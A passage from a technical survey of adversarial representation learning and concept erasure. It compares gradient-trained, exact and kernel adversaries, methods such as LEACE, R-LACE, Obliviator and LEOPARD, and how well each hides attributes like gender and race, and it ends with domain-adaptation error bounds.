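Scaling adds no information and doesn't let the attacker compute any new functions, because the first layer of a network can do the same scaling with its own weights and constants. Suppose an encoder gives every man the value 5.001 and every woman 4.999. Scaling moves them to +1 and −1, where a logistic attacker with a weight of 2 assigns each person's true gender a probability of 88%. Without scaling, the same predictions require a weight of 2,000 and a constant of −10,000. Plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 initially changes the weight by 0.00005 per step, and at that pace it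 would take 40 million steps to reach 2,000.

The adversary's class therefore already contained the successful attacker, but ordinary training had failed to find it. This also helps explain Roy and Boddeti's own result on Adult, where the attacker was less accurate than always answering "male".

Gupta and colleagues added batch normalisation, which does much the same scaling during training, to the adversary. This made little difference, which suggests that scale was not the adversary's only problem. They conclude that these methods may merely obscure the attribute. Some of the representations these methods produced led to larger parity gaps than an ordinary network trained without a fairness constraint.

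The fairness that a method achieves can also depend heavily on the type of model that later uses the representation. Gupta and colleagues trained many encoders with each method, then plotted the accuracy of income predictions against the parity gap. They summarised each plot by the area covering the combinations that the method could achieve, where 1 is ideal. For LAFTR, the adversarial method of Madras and colleagues, the area was 0.235 when the later model was a logistic regression but only 0.089 when it was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. For Gupta and colleagues' own method, which adds noise to limit the information in $z$, the area barely changed, from 0.309 to 0.303.

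In *Fair Normalizing Flows*, Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021) essentially reproduced the preprocessing attack on a version of Adult with only categorical features. They also attacked LAFTR with a larger network.

| Training method | Adversary in training | Gender accuracy within the adversary's class | Gender accuracy after the attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy objective | Two layers of 64 units | 50.00% | 85.18% | Preprocessing |
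| LAFTR | One layer of 8 units | 72.05% | 84.58% | Three layers of 200 units |
| Adversarial Forgetting | Two layers of 50 units | 66.68% | 74.50% | Preprocessing |

The paper uses balanced accuracy because the groups differ in size, so a useless adversary can score exactly 50% even though two thirds of the people in the data are men. By that measure, the encoder trained with the entropy objective appeared to hide gender perfectly, but it revealed gender to an attacker who changed only the preprocessing.

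Balunović and colleagues classify all three attacks as coming from outside the adversary's class. That description fits the attack on LAFTR, whose adversary had only eight hidden units, although the attacker's larger network may also have been easier to train. It fits standard scaling less well, because scaling leaves the class of functions unchanged. The jump from 50% to 85% therefore probably reflects an optimisation gap more than a class gap. LAFTR already leaked a good deal to adversaries within the class, at 72.05%.

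Another test used synthetic data for which perfect removal was possible. One group lay in two clusters at (−3, 3) and (3, 3), and the other at (−3, −3) and (3, −3). The task label was 1 when the two coordinates had the same sign. An encoder given each point's group can reverse both signs for the second group. The groups then overlap exactly, and the first coordinate still predicts the label almost perfectly. In 100 runs from different random starts, adversarial training rarely found a representation that hid the group. Its failures on real data therefore need not come from a conflict between the task and the hidden attribute.

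### Automated attackers

An attacker chosen by hand may be a poor choice. In *10 Years of Fair Representations*, Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) instead chose attackers with automated machine learning (AutoML), which searches over preprocessing steps, types of model and settings. They ran about 110,000 AutoML fits against eight methods, including an adversarially trained classifier, on six datasets. They conclude that methods with a deterministic encoder, which always gives the same record the same $z$, have serious trouble removing sensitive information unless they also round $z$ coarsely.

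They had expected this from a theorem. If every layer of a network is one-to-one, no two records receive the same representation. An unlimited attacker could then work back from $z$ to the original record, so $z$ contains exactly as much information about $s$ as $x$ does. The theorem does not apply to networks that add random noise, store $z$ with very few bits, or use the common ReLU function. ReLU turns all negative numbers into zero, so it can merge different records.

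The theorem is less damaging in practice than it sounds. A layer with fewer outputs than inputs is not one-to-one over all possible inputs, though with typical weights it will still keep a finite list of records distinct. Even then, an attacker may not be able to learn a rule from those records that predicts gender for new people. But the argument applies to OptNet-ARL as much as to gradient reversal, since both normally use deterministic encoders, and solving the adversary exactly does not make such an encoder remove any information in the strict sense.

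### Learned and exact adversaries side by side

Sadeghi and colleagues trained encoders with gradient steps, extragradient steps or OptNet-ARL, then froze them and trained new attackers of the same size for each. They repeated this with five random seeds. They also included the method from *On the Global Optima of Kernelized Adversarial Representation Learning*, which solves for a kernel encoder and a linear adversary together.

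| Training | Adult: income | Adult: attacker on gender | German credit: creditworthiness | German credit: attacker on age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, raw data | 85.0% | 85.0% | 80.0% | 87.0% |
| Gradient steps | 83.6% | 67.1% ± 0.5 | 76.5% | 87.1% ± 5.7 |
| Extragradient steps | 83.7% | 67.0% ± 0.5 | 75.6% | 86.8% ± 4.1 |
| OptNet-ARL | 83.8% | 67.4% ± 0.0 | 76.7% | 80.1% ± 1.5 |
| Exact encoder and linear adversary | 84.1% | 67.4% | 76.3% | 80.9% |
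| Chance level for the attacker | | about 67.4% | | about 81% |

The clearest result in favour of exact solving comes from the German credit data, which has records of 1,000 people. After gradient training, the attacker predicted age as well as it could from the raw data, but after OptNet-ARL it did no better than chance. Creditworthiness was predicted about as accurately with both methods, and OptNet-ARL's results varied much less between runs.

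The seven-point difference is suggestive, but the test was small. The reported percentages are consistent with a test set of 300 people, in which seven points are 21 people and the standard error of one accuracy is about 2.3 points. The gradient-trained result is not very precise either, since it comes from five runs with a spread of 5.7 points. The unusual result is the failure of the learned adversaries, because three older methods without any adversary also reached chance level on age, though their accuracy on creditworthiness was about four points lower.

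The representations may also have had different sizes. The paper's table of architectures lists a representation of one number for every method on both datasets, but its text gives one number for OptNet-ARL and 50 for the baselines. The results make 50 seem more likely to me. A single number could hardly reveal age as well as the raw data does and also predict creditworthiness, because the two are nearly uncorrelated in this data and both the attacker and the task predictor were logistic regressions. If the baselines did use 50 numbers, part of OptNet-ARL's advantage may come from its smaller representation.

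On Adult, every method scored at chance, so the results don't distinguish between them. They also don't establish that gender was removed. Sadeghi and colleagues report a correlation of 0.03 between income and gender, and infer that an encoder can remove gender with almost no loss in income prediction. But the counts in *A Burden Shared is a Burden Halved* imply a correlation of about 0.22. The two figures may be based on different definitions.

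An encoder could reach OptNet-ARL's exact result by passing on only its prediction of income. Since "male" is the best guess at either income level, the attacker would score 67.4% in every run, with a spread of zero. Yet someone who knew true incomes could reach a balanced accuracy of 59.8%, well above 50%. Plain accuracy barely detects this kind of leakage when the representation is a single number.

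### Photographs and a toy problem

The CelebA photographs are a harder test because the task (high cheekbones) and the hidden attribute (smiling) are related. Sadeghi and colleagues trained a deep image network at 11 values of $\lambda$ and attacked it with networks that had hidden layers of 32 and 16 units. Gradient training covered only a small part of the possible trade-offs between task accuracy and attacker accuracy, and its results varied widely between seeds. OptNet-ARL's trade-offs were better and more consistent.

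Representation size may confound this comparison too. The gradient-trained encoders produced 128 numbers, while Sadeghi and colleagues ran OptNet-ARL with both 1 and 128. They found the trade-off more stable with 1, so at least some of the stability comes from size.

When the encoder instead had to predict smiling and hide gender, which are almost unrelated in these photographs, every method hid gender without losing accuracy. A learned adversary can therefore be good enough when the task doesn't need the hidden information, but this isn't guaranteed. Gradient training failed on the German data, even though age and creditworthiness are just as weakly related there.

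The fairest of these comparisons uses a toy problem, on which every method produced two numbers. The data are red and blue points in four clusters at the corners of a square. One corner is entirely red, the opposite one entirely blue, and the other two are mixed. The encoder had to preserve the points' positions while hiding their colour. Half the points lie in a single-colour corner, so the best attacker on the raw data would guess the colour correctly about 75% of the time.

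OptNet-ARL achieved the best trade-offs and varied little between runs, and its results were almost the same with a second kernel as with the Gaussian one. The method with an exact encoder and a linear adversary also beat both gradient-trained methods. A richer adversary class can't be the reason, because the linear adversary was simpler than the small neural networks those methods used. But the method also solves for the encoder exactly, so the comparison doesn't show how much the adversary's solver contributed.

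In their later work on the trade-off between usefulness and invariance, Sadeghi and colleagues again found that common adversarial methods performed worse than their kernel solution, on a toy example and two real datasets. They note that their solution is optimal for dependence measures similar to HSIC. Another measure of leakage could have a different optimum.

### The same adversary with and without full training

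Ferber and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of the solver. They compare alternating training with training against a fully fitted logistic regression, using log loss and entropy as penalties in both. They ran each method with five penalty weights and five seeds. For several limits on the attacker's accuracy, they report the best task accuracy among the runs that stayed below the limit. The results at the strictest limit for each dataset were as follows.

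| Dataset and hidden attribute | Limit on attacker's accuracy | No adversary | Log loss, alternating | Log loss, fully fitted | Entropy, alternating | Entropy, fully fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 98% | none | none | 70.1% | none | 70.1% |
| Heritage Health, age | 30% | none | none | 81.7% | 74.9% | 82.0% |
| Adult, gender | 68% | 82.2% | 81.6% | 82.5% | 81.9% | 81.9% |
| German credit, gender | 90% | 69.3% | 69.7% | 72.0% | 70.7% | 73.3% |

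"None" means that no run stayed below the limit. Task accuracy is higher with the fully fitted adversary in every comparison, though the difference is only 0.06 points on Adult with the entropy penalty.

Most of these limits are too loose to be much evidence of removal. On COMPAS, where the task is to predict reoffending from the records of criminal defendants, the three limits on an attacker's accuracy at identifying race are 97%, 99% and 100%. On German credit, the limits range from 90% to 100%. On Adult, the ordinary network trained without an adversary already meets the 68% limit, so meeting it is not evidence that adversarial training removed anything.

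Heritage Health, a dataset of insurance and medical records, is the exception. The hidden attribute is age, divided into nine groups. The ordinary network does not meet the 30% limit, so a method has to remove some information about age to qualify. With the entropy penalty, fully fitting the adversary improved task accuracy by about seven points, which is the best evidence in the paper for training the adversary to its optimum.

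All these numbers are somewhat optimistic because each is the best of up to 25 runs, picked by test accuracy. A method whose runs vary more is also more likely to benefit from a lucky one. The German scores are all multiples of 1/300, which suggests 300 test records, so the difference between 72.0% and 69.7% would be seven records.

The attacker is a logistic regression, the same kind of model that the fully fitted method trained against. This makes the comparison a fair test of the optimisation gap, but it can't detect a class gap, because a logistic regression would not recover information that the encoder had moved into a nonlinear pattern.

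Ferber and colleagues also measured the parity gap of the task predictor, which doesn't depend on the attacker. Here the advantage was less consistent. On Heritage Health, with the gap limited to below 40 points, alternating training with log loss achieved 70.8% task accuracy, while no fully fitted run met the limit. With the entropy penalty, alternating training achieved 70.7% and full fitting 68.8%. On Adult, with the gap limited to below 10 points, alternating training was more accurate with the entropy penalty (81.5% to 80.1%) and slightly less accurate with log loss. At looser limits, and on the other two datasets, full fitting did better.

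### Comparisons since 2025

Recent work now mostly compares ways of measuring dependence instead of solvers. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, describe adversarial removal as often incomplete and potentially unstable. They replace the adversary with an HSIC penalty and train a second network to reconstruct the original input from $z$ and $s$ together, so that $z$ keeps everything except the sensitive attribute. When hiding gender in short biographies, they report less leakage at a given accuracy on profession than earlier methods, including the HSIC-based method of Akbari and colleagues. Neither of these two HSIC-based methods trains an adversary, so the comparison is little evidence about how to solve for one.

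*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) notes that nonlinear models can still recover an attribute after a closed-form linear method is used to remove it, and describes preventing nonlinear recovery as largely an open problem.

Attacks have since become more demanding. Akbari and colleagues train ten attackers on each representation and report the highest accuracy. Three are neural networks with two hidden layers of 128 units, started from different random seeds. The other seven are support vector machines, which look for a boundary between the groups, with a Gaussian kernel and different settings. Some settings allow very intricate boundaries, which can separate groups that an encoder has mixed together without making their distributions match. Akbari and colleagues attribute the failures of earlier attackers mainly to difficulty in training them, as Gupta and colleagues' scaling attack had suggested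 five years earlier.

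## What can ridge and kernel adversaries not detect?

Ridge and kernel adversaries can be solved exactly, so if they miss information, the cause is their penalty, their class of functions or the records used to fit them, not incomplete optimisation. An encoder can exploit each of these limits, and small examples show how misleading the adversary's loss can then be about the information that remains.

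### Differences that are too small

Code gender as $s = \pm 1$, with equally many men and women, and let the representation be the single number $z = cs$. As in the earlier two-group example, the best linear adversary has a penalised loss of

$$\frac{\gamma}{c^2 + \gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.01$, the loss is 0.01 at $c = 1$ and 0.99 at $c = 0.01$. The maximum is 1, so an encoder that shrinks $z$ a hundredfold raises the loss almost as much as one that removes gender entirely, even though the sign of $z$ still reveals everyone's gender.

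The ridge penalty causes this. To predict ±1 from ±0.01, the adversary would need a weight of 100, which would add $0.01 \times 100^2 = 100$ to its loss. A weight of 0.99 minimizes the loss, so the adversary predicts ±0.0099. As with the earlier 51% predictions, every guess is right even though the loss is nearly maximal.

HSIC has the same weakness if the kernel's width is fixed. With a Gaussian kernel and $\sigma = 1$, the HSIC between $z$ and $s$ is 0.43 at $c = 1$ and 0.0001 at $c = 0.01$. Simai and colleagues prove in general that shrinking a representation sends its HSIC with any other variable to zero. Mutual information, another measure of dependence, stays the same because reversible changes cannot alter it.

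Dividing each number in $z$ by its standard deviation undoes the shrinking. OptNet-ARL instead scales each person's representation to length 1, which doesn't help if the groups differ by a small angle. Suppose $z$ has two numbers, and men lie on the unit circle at an angle of +0.01 radians and women at −0.01 radians. In a balanced batch of 100 people, the pattern that separates men from women has an eigenvalue of 0.01. With OptNet-ARL's published settings, the adversary counts 1% of this pattern as leakage.

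A kernel whose width adapts to the data is a better defence. Akbari and colleagues set $\sigma$ from the median distance between people's representations. They also scale each representation, which worked better for them than standardising each number. Simai and colleagues do the same but recompute $\sigma$ for every batch and never let it fall below 0.05, so the original problem returns if typical distances become much smaller than that.

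Shrinking is only one of many reversible changes that can make an attribute harder to find. Simai and colleagues tested another, called MiMiC, on internal states of the language model Qwen2.5-7B. MiMiC matches the averages and covariances of the states for toxic and harmless prompts. A new attacker could distinguish the two kinds of prompt with 86.8% accuracy before the change and 71.3% after it. An attacker who knew the transformation and reversed it reached 84.9%.

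### Information in combinations

Logistic regression could not predict gender in the earlier example with four clusters in a plane. The simplest version of that example has two independent random signs, $a_1$ and $a_2$, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. Let $z = (a_1, a_2)$ and $s = a_1 a_2$. Neither sign is correlated with $s$, so every linear adversary is at chance, at any scale and with any penalty. A quadratic adversary can use the product $a_1 a_2$, so it always predicts $s$ correctly.

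The example extends to $k$ signs, with $s = a_1 a_2 \cdots a_k$. An adversary that uses polynomials of degree lower than $k$ is at chance. This is because the square of a sign is 1, so every term in a polynomial reduces to a product of different signs. A term of degree lower than $k$ lacks at least one of the $k$ signs, say $a_j$, so multiplying the term by $s$ leaves a product that contains $a_j$ and averages to zero. Therefore no term is correlated with $s$, and neither is any sum of terms. At degree $k$, the single term $a_1 a_2 \cdots a_k$ equals $s$.

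A Gaussian kernel includes polynomials of every degree, but it gives high degrees little weight. The table shows the share of the leakage that a standard kernel ridge adversary with $\gamma = 10^{-4}$ detects when it has data on the whole population. The wide kernel follows a common rule of setting $\sigma^2$ to the average squared distance between two people, which here is $2k$.

| Number of signs | Share counted, wide kernel | Share counted, $\sigma = 0.5$ |
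|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.7% | 99.96% |
| 3 | 97% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 60% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 6% | 99.7% |
| 6 | 0.2% | 99.4% |

With six signs, the wide kernel misses nearly everything, although a 64-entry lookup table would predict $s$ perfectly. The narrow kernel works because it treats each combination of signs as a separate case. With 20 signs there are about a million combinations, and the narrow kernel's share also falls to 1%.

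### Patterns finer than the kernel or the sample

The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, meaning that its population HSIC is zero only for independent variables. The kernel gives every pattern a positive weight, but that weight can be far too small to detect in real data.

With the wide kernel and five signs, the HSIC between $z$ and $s$ is about 0.000006. In a sample of $n$ people, chance alone makes HSIC fluctuate by roughly $0.2/n$, so the signal only matches the noise at around 32,000 people. A lookup table needs one example of each of the 32 sign combinations, which takes about 130 people on average.

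Narrowing a kernel does not always help an adversary detect a fine pattern. Suppose an encoder gives each person a score between 0 and 100 with one decimal place, and the last digit is even for men and odd for women. A Gaussian kernel with $\sigma = 0.2$ gives this alternating pattern about five billionths of the weight it gives to a slow trend across the range. With $\sigma = 0.03$, the kernel separates neighbouring scores, but in a batch of 100 people spread over 1,001 possible scores, almost everyone is similar only to themselves. The adversary can fit the batch almost perfectly whether the gender labels are real or shuffled, so its loss gives the encoder no useful training signal. For about nine in ten new people, the adversary can only predict the average.

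With tens of thousands of records, each score would have dozens of people, and the narrow kernel would reliably detect the pattern. The finest pattern an adversary can detect therefore depends on both its kernel and how much data it has. Akbari and colleagues explicitly assume that any dependence worth detecting varies smoothly. In their experiments, narrower kernels led to more aggressive removal. They suggest that such kernels also respond to chance correlations, and that removing these discards useful information.

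### What it takes to defeat every linear adversary

For linear adversaries, a theorem in *LEACE* says exactly what complete removal requires. The theorem covers any attribute with a finite number of values and any loss that is convex in the prediction. No linear predictor can beat the best constant prediction on all such losses if and only if every number in $z$ has zero covariance with an indicator for every value of $s$. This is the same as the earlier condition that all groups have equal averages. For men and women, the covariance is

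$$\text{Cov}(z_j, s) = p(1-p)\left(\bar z_j^{\text{men}} - \bar z_j^{\text{women}}\right),$$

where $s$ is 1 for men and 0 for women, and $p$ is the fraction of men.

One direction of the proof is that if men and women have the same average representation, no linear predictor can achieve a lower loss than giving everybody the same prediction. A linear predictor's average output for men equals its output on their average representation. Because the loss is convex, the average loss over men is at least the loss at that average output. The same holds for women. Since the two average representations are equal, giving everybody that one output does at least as well as the linear predictor.

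For the other direction, we start from the best constant prediction under log loss and add a weight on $z_j$. The slope of the loss with respect to this weight, at zero, is $-\text{Cov}(z_j, s)$. If the covariance is not zero, a small enough weight of the same sign lowers the loss, so the constant was not optimal.

The theorem also limits the scale problem. If a linear ridge adversary's loss exactly equals the variance of $s$, the covariance between $z$ and $s$ is zero and every linear predictor fails on the records used, whatever the ridge penalty. This guarantee does not extend to nonlinear predictors or other records. Shrinking $z$ brings the loss close to the variance of $s$ but never makes them equal, so a loss of 99% of the variance guarantees very little.

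*LEACE* also gives a formula that makes the averages equal while changing the representation as little as possible on average:

$$r(z) = z - W^{+} P W (z - \bar z).$$

$W$ rescales the data so that its coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. $P$ projects onto the directions in which the rescaled data correlate with $s$. There is only one such direction when $s$ is gender. $W^{+}$ reverses the rescaling.

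Suppose $z$ consists of two numbers, $z_1$ and $z_2$, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Their correlation is 0.8, and only $z_1$ is correlated with gender. Setting $z_1$ to 0 would remove the linear information about gender, with a mean squared change of 1. The formula instead replaces $z_1$ with $0.8z_2$, the best linear prediction of $z_1$ from $z_2$, which reduces the mean squared change to 0.36.

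In *LEACE*, erasing gender from BERT representations of short biographies reduced logistic regression to chance at predicting gender. A profession classifier's accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical difference between men and women in how often it recognised their true profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier on the cleaned representations raised its accuracy to 78.1%, but the gap between men and women went back up to 0.158. The theorem doesn't rule out such a gap, because choosing the highest of 28 profession scores is a nonlinear step.

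### A linear game solved by gradient steps

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, treat the same task as a min-max game. The encoder is a projection $P$ that removes a fixed number of directions from an existing representation, and the adversary is a linear model with weights $w$:

$$\max_P \min_w \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\left(s_i, w^\top P z_i\right).$$

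With squared error and centred data, the solution has a formula: the projection removes the single direction given by the covariances between $z$ and $s$. The R-LACE paper had no formula for logistic regression, so its method takes alternating gradient steps. During training, $P$ can remove directions partially, which makes the set of possible matrices convex. The method ends close to a true projection, but it is not guaranteed to converge. The later theorem in *LEACE* implies that gradient steps aren't needed here, because removing the covariance direction also works against logistic regression.

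On GloVe word vectors, removing one direction with R-LACE reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on gender from near-perfect to nearly chance. In *LEACE*'s comparison on BERT, R-LACE came close to complete linear removal but took about 100 times as long as LEACE's formula.

The linear adversary failed almost completely to predict gender from the cleaned word vectors, but a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel and a network with one hidden layer both predicted it with over 90% accuracy. The leakage therefore comes from restricting the adversary to linear functions.

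Ravfogel and colleagues also compared R-LACE with gradient reversal on BERT models fine-tuned to predict profession. Always guessing the more common gender would be correct 53.5% of the time.

| Method | New classifier on gender | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 85.4% | 84.7% |
| Gradient reversal, linear adversary | 99.4% | 84.7% |
| Gradient reversal, network adversary | 98.0% | 83.7% |
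| Fine-tuning, then R-LACE | 53.6% | 83.4% |

Both gradient-reversal adversaries had ended training near chance, yet new classifiers recovered gender almost perfectly. The 85.4% in the first row is probably too low, so the comparison doesn't show that adversarial training made the leak worse. When Ravfogel and colleagues used an older method to remove one direction from the fine-tuned representation, the classifier's accuracy rose to 96.3%. Removing a direction can't add information, so the first classifier must have missed some. The scores of 98% and 99.4% do prove a leak, because a classifier couldn't reach them if the information were gone.

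The comparison doesn't isolate the solver, because R-LACE changes a finished representation while gradient reversal trains the whole network. Still, it is strong evidence that a learned adversary can miss easily recovered information, and that a simple linear method can remove much of that information.

### Does protection against one kernel transfer to others?

Linear erasure can also be applied to the longer list of features that a kernel computes. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) found that this hides gender reasonably well from an attacker that uses the same kernel as the eraser, but other nonlinear attackers could still recover it.

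One kernel can appear more general than another and still lack some of its features. For example, the quadratic kernel $(z \cdot z')^2$ contains the products of pairs of numbers in $z$ but not the numbers themselves, so protection against it doesn't guarantee protection against even a linear attacker. Changing a kernel's settings, such as its width, also changes its features.

Akbari and colleagues point out that linear erasure within a kernel's features stops linear adversaries on those features, but a later attacker can combine the features in a nonlinear way. For example, suppose $a_1$ and $a_2$ are signs and the information to erase is $s = a_1 a_2$. The features of the kernel $(1 + z \cdot z')^2$ include $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_1 a_2$. Erasure deletes the third because it equals $s$. The first two remain because neither is correlated with $s$, so an attacker can recover $s$ by multiplying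 them. Removing the correlation guarantees independence only in special cases, such as when the features are roughly normally distributed.

*LEACE* conjectures that stopping a general nonlinear attacker without damaging the representation is computationally infeasible unless the process that generated the data is known in detail. In the worst case, a representation could contain the attribute in encrypted form, which a Bayes-optimal adversary would recover but no practical adversary could find during training.

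### Hiding the attribute from later kernels

Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, changes the order of the two steps: it first transforms the representation with a neural encoder, then measures HSIC on the encoder's output. The encoder therefore has to produce an output in which the kernel cannot detect $s$, instead of deleting some of the kernel's features and releasing the rest. With two signs, the encoder could not pass on both $a_1$ and $a_2$, because a Gaussian kernel applied to them would detect their product.

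The encoder is trained to minimise the HSIC between its output and the sensitive attribute, while keeping the output's HSIC high with the original representation, the current encoder's input and, if labels are available, the task. The original representation matters even when task labels are available, because HSIC adds up many patterns and training tends to remove the weak ones, and a pattern that is weakly related to the task may be more strongly related to the original representation.

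Akbari and colleagues tested Obliviator on the biographies, where it had to hide gender, and on two sets of tweets, where it had to hide race. It brought their strongest attacker close to chance on all three. The best competing method fell short by the following amounts.

| BERT representation | Mention, race | Sentiment, race | Biographies, gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, task labels available | 12 points | 13 points | 14 points |
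| Frozen, no task labels | 12 points | 9 points | 8 points |

Such results depended heavily on the choice of attackers. In one experiment, Akbari and colleagues trained a single encoder with four hidden layers, without Obliviator's sequence of steps. Neural-network attackers did no better than chance, but a support vector machine with a narrow Gaussian kernel ($\sigma \approx 0.22$) reached about 80%. After Akbari and colleagues reduced the representation to fewer dimensions, the networks did about as well as the support vector machine.

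Neither a network with five hidden layers nor random forests found more leakage than the standard set of ten attackers. The deeper network's accuracy on its own training records also fell to nearly chance as erasure progressed, which suggests that the encoder had mixed the groups together and not just scrambled them. However, a flexible enough model can always memorise a finite sample, so this test depends on choosing an attacker of reasonable capacity.

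Erasure reduced accuracy on the main task more when the training data was unbalanced. In one test on tweets, the method had to reduce an attacker's accuracy on race to 55%. Sentiment accuracy was then 74.5% when race and sentiment were unrelated in the training data, but 57.8% when 80% of happy tweets and 20% of sad ones were in African-American English. Akbari and colleagues attribute the drop to a biased estimate of HSIC, but some loss is unavoidable because sentiment alone predicts race correctly for 80% of the unbalanced training tweets.

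Obliviator is not guaranteed to find the best encoder. A single encoder trained on the same loss levelled off and began to oscillate before erasure was complete. Akbari and colleagues describe a closed-form guarantee for optimal nonlinear erasure as an open problem.

### Matching the groups with a projection

LEOPARD, the method in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, uses a simpler encoder, a linear projection trained to minimise the distance between the groups' average kernel features. For two groups, this amounts to minimising HSIC. To detect patterns of different sizes, LEOPARD sums five Gaussian kernels whose widths range from an eighth of the average distance between people to twice that distance.

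A population distance of zero would mean that the two groups had identical distributions, and therefore identical averages. Training did not reach zero, so it could leave even a linear signal behind. Applying *LEACE*'s formula first fixed this with almost no downside. On word vectors, attackers predicted gender with 57.3% accuracy after LEOPARD alone and 51.8% when the linear step was added, where chance was 50%. LEOPARD alone kept 75 dimensions, while the version with the linear step kept 125.

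On the biographies, the combined method with 150 dimensions allowed 55.9% accuracy on gender and kept 65.5% accuracy on profession. With 50 dimensions, both accuracies were 54.1%. The attackers were all standard neural networks, so they may have missed leakage of the kind that Akbari and colleagues found with support vector machines.

### Preserving what the attribute does not explain

Simai and colleagues argue that Obliviator discards too much because a high HSIC with the input is a poor measure of how much information survives. Their own method preserves information through reconstruction instead. If $\hat x$ is the second network's reconstruction of the original representation $x$ from $z$ and $s$, the loss is

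$$\lVert x - \hat x(z, s) \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \text{HSIC}(z, s),$$

averaged over the data.

They prove that if reconstruction is perfect and $z$ is independent of $s$ in the population, then $z$ keeps as much information about $x$ as any deterministic representation independent of $s$ can. With $I$ for mutual information and $H$ for entropy, independence gives

$$I(x; z) = H(x \mid s) - H(x \mid z, s).$$

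The first term on the right doesn't depend on the encoder. Perfect reconstruction makes the second term zero, so $z$ keeps as much information as possible.

The theorem assumes that everything in $x$ apart from the sensitive attribute is independent of it. This is unlikely to hold for gender and profession. In a synthetic test, Simai and colleagues made the attribute depend more and more on one of three hidden factors. Attackers stayed at chance throughout, and the encoder gradually lost information about that factor while keeping the other two. The theorem also describes an ideal representation, which training on a finite sample is not guaranteed to find.

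On the biographies with BERT, the method reduced an attacker's accuracy on gender to about 56%, compared with 53.7% for always guessing the majority. At this level, it kept about 74% accuracy on profession, compared with 56% for Obliviator without profession labels and 61% with them. It also outperformed Obliviator on the other language models that Simai and colleagues tested. With DeepSeek, for instance, it kept 76% accuracy on profession at a gender accuracy of about 57%, while Obliviator kept between 50% and 70%. The figures are somewhat optimistic for every method because they come from the best of five training runs for each.

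The main attacker was a network with five hidden layers. It was trained from three random starts, and the reported accuracy is the highest of the three. The other attackers were a smaller network, support vector machines with seven settings, and nearest neighbours, which predicts a person's attribute from the most similar people in the training data.

| Hidden attribute | Majority guess | Four-layer network | Support vector machine | Nearest neighbours |
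|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, gender | 53.7% | 55.6% | 54.3% | 56.8% |
| Mention, race | 50.1% | 52.9% | 56.0% | 57.3% |
| Sentiment, race | 63.1% | 64.1% | 63.8% | 62.4% |

On the mention data, the network detected 2.8 points of leakage and nearest neighbours detected 7.2, so relying on the network alone would have missed more than half of the leakage.

Simai and colleagues also tested for dependence without training an attacker. They computed the exact HSIC between $z$ and race on held-out tweets, then shuffled the race labels 500 times and recomputed it each time. They rejected independence if the real value exceeded about 95% of the shuffled ones. They repeated the test on 20 separate samples of each size. If $z$ and race were independent, about one test in 20 would reject by chance.

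| Data and representation | 1,000 tweets | 2,000 tweets | 5,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention, original BERT | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Mention, after erasure | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Sentiment, original BERT | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Sentiment, after erasure | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

Erasure reduced HSIC at least 84-fold on the mention data and 67-fold on the sentiment data, but judging by the results for 5,000 tweets, some dependence almost certainly remained. The same test on only 1,000 tweets would not have detected it.

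## How strong should the adversary be for domain adaptation?

Domain adaptation hides the domain only to make a classifier trained on labelled source data more accurate on unlabelled target data, so it does no harm if an attacker can still tell the two domains apart. The developer also knows which classifier will use the representation, so the adversary doesn't have to stand in for every model that someone else might train later.

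### A bound on target error

The theoretical case for hiding the domain is a bound that Shai Ben-David and colleagues developed between 2006 and 2010. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, state it for any yes-or-no classifier $h$ from a class $\mathcal{H}$. Without the terms for finite samples, it is

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2} d + e^*.$$

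Here $\varepsilon_S$ and $\varepsilon_T$ are the source and target errors, and $e^*$ is the smallest sum of the two that any single classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ can achieve. The divergence $d$ compares how often two classifiers disagree in each domain:

$$d = 2 \max_{h, h' \in \mathcal{H}} \left| P_S(h \ne h') - P_T(h \ne h') \right|.$$

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier with the smallest joint error. Whenever $h$ is wrong on a target example, either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree, so $\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_T(h^*) + P_T(h \ne h^*)$. Their rate of disagreement is at most $d/2$ higher on the target than on the source. On the source, they disagree only when one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most $\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_S(h^*)$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound. For example, if the source error is 2%, $d/2 = 0.1$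 and $e^* = 0.03$, the target error is at most 15%.

The maximum in $d$ is reached by the adversary that best guesses the domain from whether two label classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ disagree. A partly trained adversary underestimates $d$, and the bound no longer holds with that estimate. But the adversary only needs to be optimal among adversaries of this kind. A stronger one may detect differences between the domains that could not affect any classifier in $\mathcal{H}$, and the encoder may discard useful information to hide them.

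In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues recommend an adversary class that contains the class of label classifiers, but this isn't always enough. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) describes a square in which source points fill the upper-left and lower-right quarters and target points fill the other two. If the label classifiers and the adversary are all straight lines through the centre, the adversary can't tell the domains apart better than chance, because every such line has half of each domain on either side. Yet a classifier that checks whether a point is in the right half and one that checks whether it is in the lower half agree on every source point and disagree on every target point, so $d$ has its maximum value of 2. If the first gives the true label, the second makes no mistakes on the source and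 is wrong about every target point. An adversary that combined two lines could tell the domains apart.

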